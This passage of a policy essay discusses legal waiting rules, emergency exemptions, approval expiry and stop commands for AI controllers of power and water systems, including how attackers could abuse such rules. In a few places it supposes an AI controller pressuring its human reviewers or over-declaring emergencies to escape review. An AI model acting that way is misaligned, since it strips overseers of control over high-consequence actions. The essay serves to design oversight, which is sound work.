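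Limiting AI to an advisory role also does little if staff forward its plans unread. In a later post on Energy Central, *“Human in the loop” isn’t enough*, Alrich argues that an AI could pressure the person it advises, so two or three people may need to approve the most consequential actions. His main example is a lawsuit over a chatbot user's suicide, which is weak evidence about trained dispatchers using specialised software. The experiments in which people followed wrong suggestions support his concern better.

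Others, including Zhang and colleagues, object that human review cannot keep pace with operations. Bimonte (2026), in *From manual response to machine-speed defense*, argues that securing public services depends on closing the gap between seeing a threat and stopping it. This is a good argument against reviewing every command, but a weaker one against a rule that covers only rare actions. If a controller issues 2,000 commands a day and the rule holds two of them for ten minutes each, the other 1,998 go ahead without delay.

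Fast cyber defence needs particular care when it affects physical equipment. Blocking a suspicious login affects only computers, but disconnecting a pumping station's controller may stop the pumps. At Optus, isolating equipment as a precaution caused the outage. Operators should therefore test in advance which devices their defensive software may isolate immediately and what keeps running when it does.

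A hard limit, such as equipment that stops a valve from opening while the pressure is above 8 bar, adds no delay. Operators should use such limits wherever engineers can foresee the danger. However, the limits may not prevent a harmful combination of actions that nobody foresaw, and a very strict limit could block an unusual action that an emergency requires.

Simulating an action before taking it can find many of those combinations. A simulation takes from a few seconds to several minutes, so a law that required one would in effect impose a short deliberation delay, ending when the result was ready. Simulation would not catch an error that the simulator shares with the controller, or reveal that a repair crew was working on a line shown as free.

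Liability would let operators choose their own safeguards and make them pay for any harm. This would reward a company that found something better than waiting. But a company worth $2 billion cannot pay for a $10 billion blackout, so it may not take the largest losses fully into account. Courts would also struggle to decide how much of the harm came from the AI's plan, a faulty relay or the weather. Liability would probably work best alongside a waiting rule, with an unjustified failure to wait counting as evidence of negligence.

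### Dividing the rule between a statute and a standard

The numbers in a waiting rule will go out of date, as the early thresholds for trading halts did. A statute could require operators to hold and check certain actions, while a technical standard set the length of the delay in minutes and the threshold in megawatts. Engineers could then revise the numbers without new legislation. Montana's act does something similar by referring operators to the latest version of the US government's AI risk framework.

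The standard may arrive late, however. CISA notes that current AI standards mostly suit ordinary information technology rather than operational technology, and late standards were one reason the EU's duties were postponed by 16 months. Until the standard is ready, a statute could set a simple provisional rule, such as a ten-minute wait before irreversible actions while the system is in a safe hold.

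### Who may declare an emergency

An emergency exemption lets an action go ahead without the required wait when waiting would cause serious harm. Somebody has to decide when it applies. A shift supervisor can decide if there are a few minutes to spare, and may know things that are not in the data, but a person would be too slow in a cascade like the one in Spain.

An AI controller could declare the emergency in time, but it would then be deciding whether its own actions needed review. If its training rewards quick results, it may learn to declare emergencies too often. Even without that bias, many of its declarations would be false because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 held actions respond to real emergencies, and the controller recognises 95 per cent of those but also declares an emergency in 1 per cent of the other cases. It would declare about 19 emergencies, and about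 half would be false.

A better arrangement would let the AI request an exemption and have separate equipment grant it. The equipment would rely on sensors the AI cannot adjust, and would check for conditions engineers had set in advance, such as a voltage above a certain level for five seconds. This automatic exemption should cover only responses that engineers have tested for that kind of emergency. Any other response would need a supervisor's approval.

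Some laws, such as the US pipeline rules, set deadlines for acting. If an operator cannot meet such a deadline and also comply with the waiting rule, the deadline should take precedence.

### When time runs out without a decision

A reviewer may still be busy or unsure when the delay ends. Alrich's rule that the AI must never decide for a silent human makes sense in a safe hold but can do harm when the danger is growing. A law could set different defaults for different situations.

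| Situation when the delay ends | Possible default |
|---|---|
| The system is still in a safe hold | The action lapses, and the controller may propose it again |
| The danger is growing and a tested fallback exists | The controller uses the fallback |
| There is no fallback, but a small first step is safe and reversible | The controller takes only that step |
| There is no fallback and the action is irreversible | The action lapses unless a supervisor releases it |

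The default for when no supervisor answers could be disastrous. A controller might propose opening a floodgate onto farmland to save a town and get no reply. If the controller is right, letting the plan lapse floods the town, but if it has misread a river gauge, acting floods the farms needlessly. The water authority should decide in advance what happens then and who can authorise it. The system should also call a second supervisor well before the time runs out.

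When the delay begins, the controller should show the reviewer the default action, which it will take if the reviewer doesn't respond. The law should hold the operator responsible for the result even if nobody made a decision during the delay, because the operator chose the default.

### Approvals that go out of date

Conditions can change between an approval and the action. Suppose a substation carries 65 megawatts and can carry 100. At 14:00 a reviewer approves moving another 30 megawatts to it at 14:15. By then its load has risen to 74, so the move would bring it to 104 megawatts and overload it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because the system relies on facts that have changed since somebody checked them.

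To prevent this, the law could require every approval to have an expiry time and a set of conditions. In this example, the reviewer's approval could be valid until 14:20, provided the substation carried no more than 70 megawatts and all its lines were in service. The controller would recheck the conditions just before acting. If the load were 74 megawatts, the controller would have to return the plan for review.

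Such conditions also reduce restarts on a day when demand keeps changing, because small changes within the approved range need no new review. The reviewer could approve some variations in advance as well, such as moving only 20 megawatts if the load is between 70 and 80.

### Cancelling every queued task

Cancelling a plan may not cancel the tasks it has already created. Gleb Tsipursky argues in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* that a stop has to reach all of them. Suppose an AI controller plans to drain a water main overnight. It schedules a valve to open at 2 a.m., sends a work order to a repair crew and asks a neighbouring utility's AI agent for extra water. If a reviewer cancels the plan at 11 p.m. but the cancellation reaches only the controller, the valve will still open. Perez describes this as a general problem with AI agents, because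 many parties share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

Sending a cancellation to every recipient works only if the controller has a complete list and all the messages arrive. A safer design makes every task depend on a permission that the device checks immediately before acting. The reviewer can then withdraw the permission in one place, and a valve, for example, will stay closed even if it never received a cancellation. However, a communications failure would also block approved tasks, so essential ones need a fallback.

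Stopping a plan halfway can also be dangerous. If the controller has closed the main's inlet but not yet opened the bypass, cancelling the remaining steps could leave customers without water. Each plan should state what the controller must do if the plan is cancelled at any given stage: stop, go back or finish safely. Operators could test this by cancelling a harmless practice plan and counting the tasks that still run.

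### Reviewing each exemption

After an operator uses an exemption, somebody who was not on that shift should review the decision, perhaps within 30 days. The reviewer would check whether the emergency was real and whether the action helped, then use a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the AI had waited as usual. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts, which would let the reviewer tell the AI's commands from the dispatcher's.

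The findings should lead to changes. If nine of a year's twelve exemptions involved the same overloaded transformer, for example, engineers should develop and test a standard response to that problem so the controller no longer needs an exemption for it. If half of the emergencies were false, the conditions for declaring one are probably too loose.

If regulators fined operators for every mistaken use of the emergency exemption, supervisors might wait out the delay during a real emergency. Regulators should instead judge each decision by what the supervisor could have known at the time, and reserve penalties for concealment and repeated misuse. They should also review cases in which waiting did harm and nobody used the exemption. Otherwise, operators would learn that waiting is always safer for them.

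### How attackers could abuse the rule

An attacker could provoke pauses by feeding a controller false readings that make ordinary conditions look unprecedented. The rule would then delay useful actions, perhaps during a heatwave, when they mattered most. The attacker could also overwhelm reviewers with strange proposals so that a harmful one received little attention, or fake an emergency to avoid review altogether.

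Protecting against one kind of abuse can make another easier. A more sensitive trigger makes it easier for an attacker to force a pause, while a broader exemption makes it easier to avoid one. Independent sensors help against both because the attacker has to falsify more than one source. A sudden rise in pauses or exemptions should alert the operator, who could return to conventional control while security staff investigate.

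The April 2022 theft from Beanstalk, a blockchain project, shows how an emergency procedure can defeat a delay. The project's members normally had about a week to vote on a proposal, but a two-thirds majority could put one into effect after a day. An attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds and waited the required day. The attacker then borrowed enough money to obtain the votes, approved and carried out the proposal, and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. The project lost about $182 million.

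The full one-day wait passed without anyone stopping the proposal. The emergency procedure required votes, which the attacker could borrow, but did not require evidence of an emergency. An exemption from the delay for AI controllers should require evidence from a source the requester cannot control, and should not let the same party request, approve and carry out the action.
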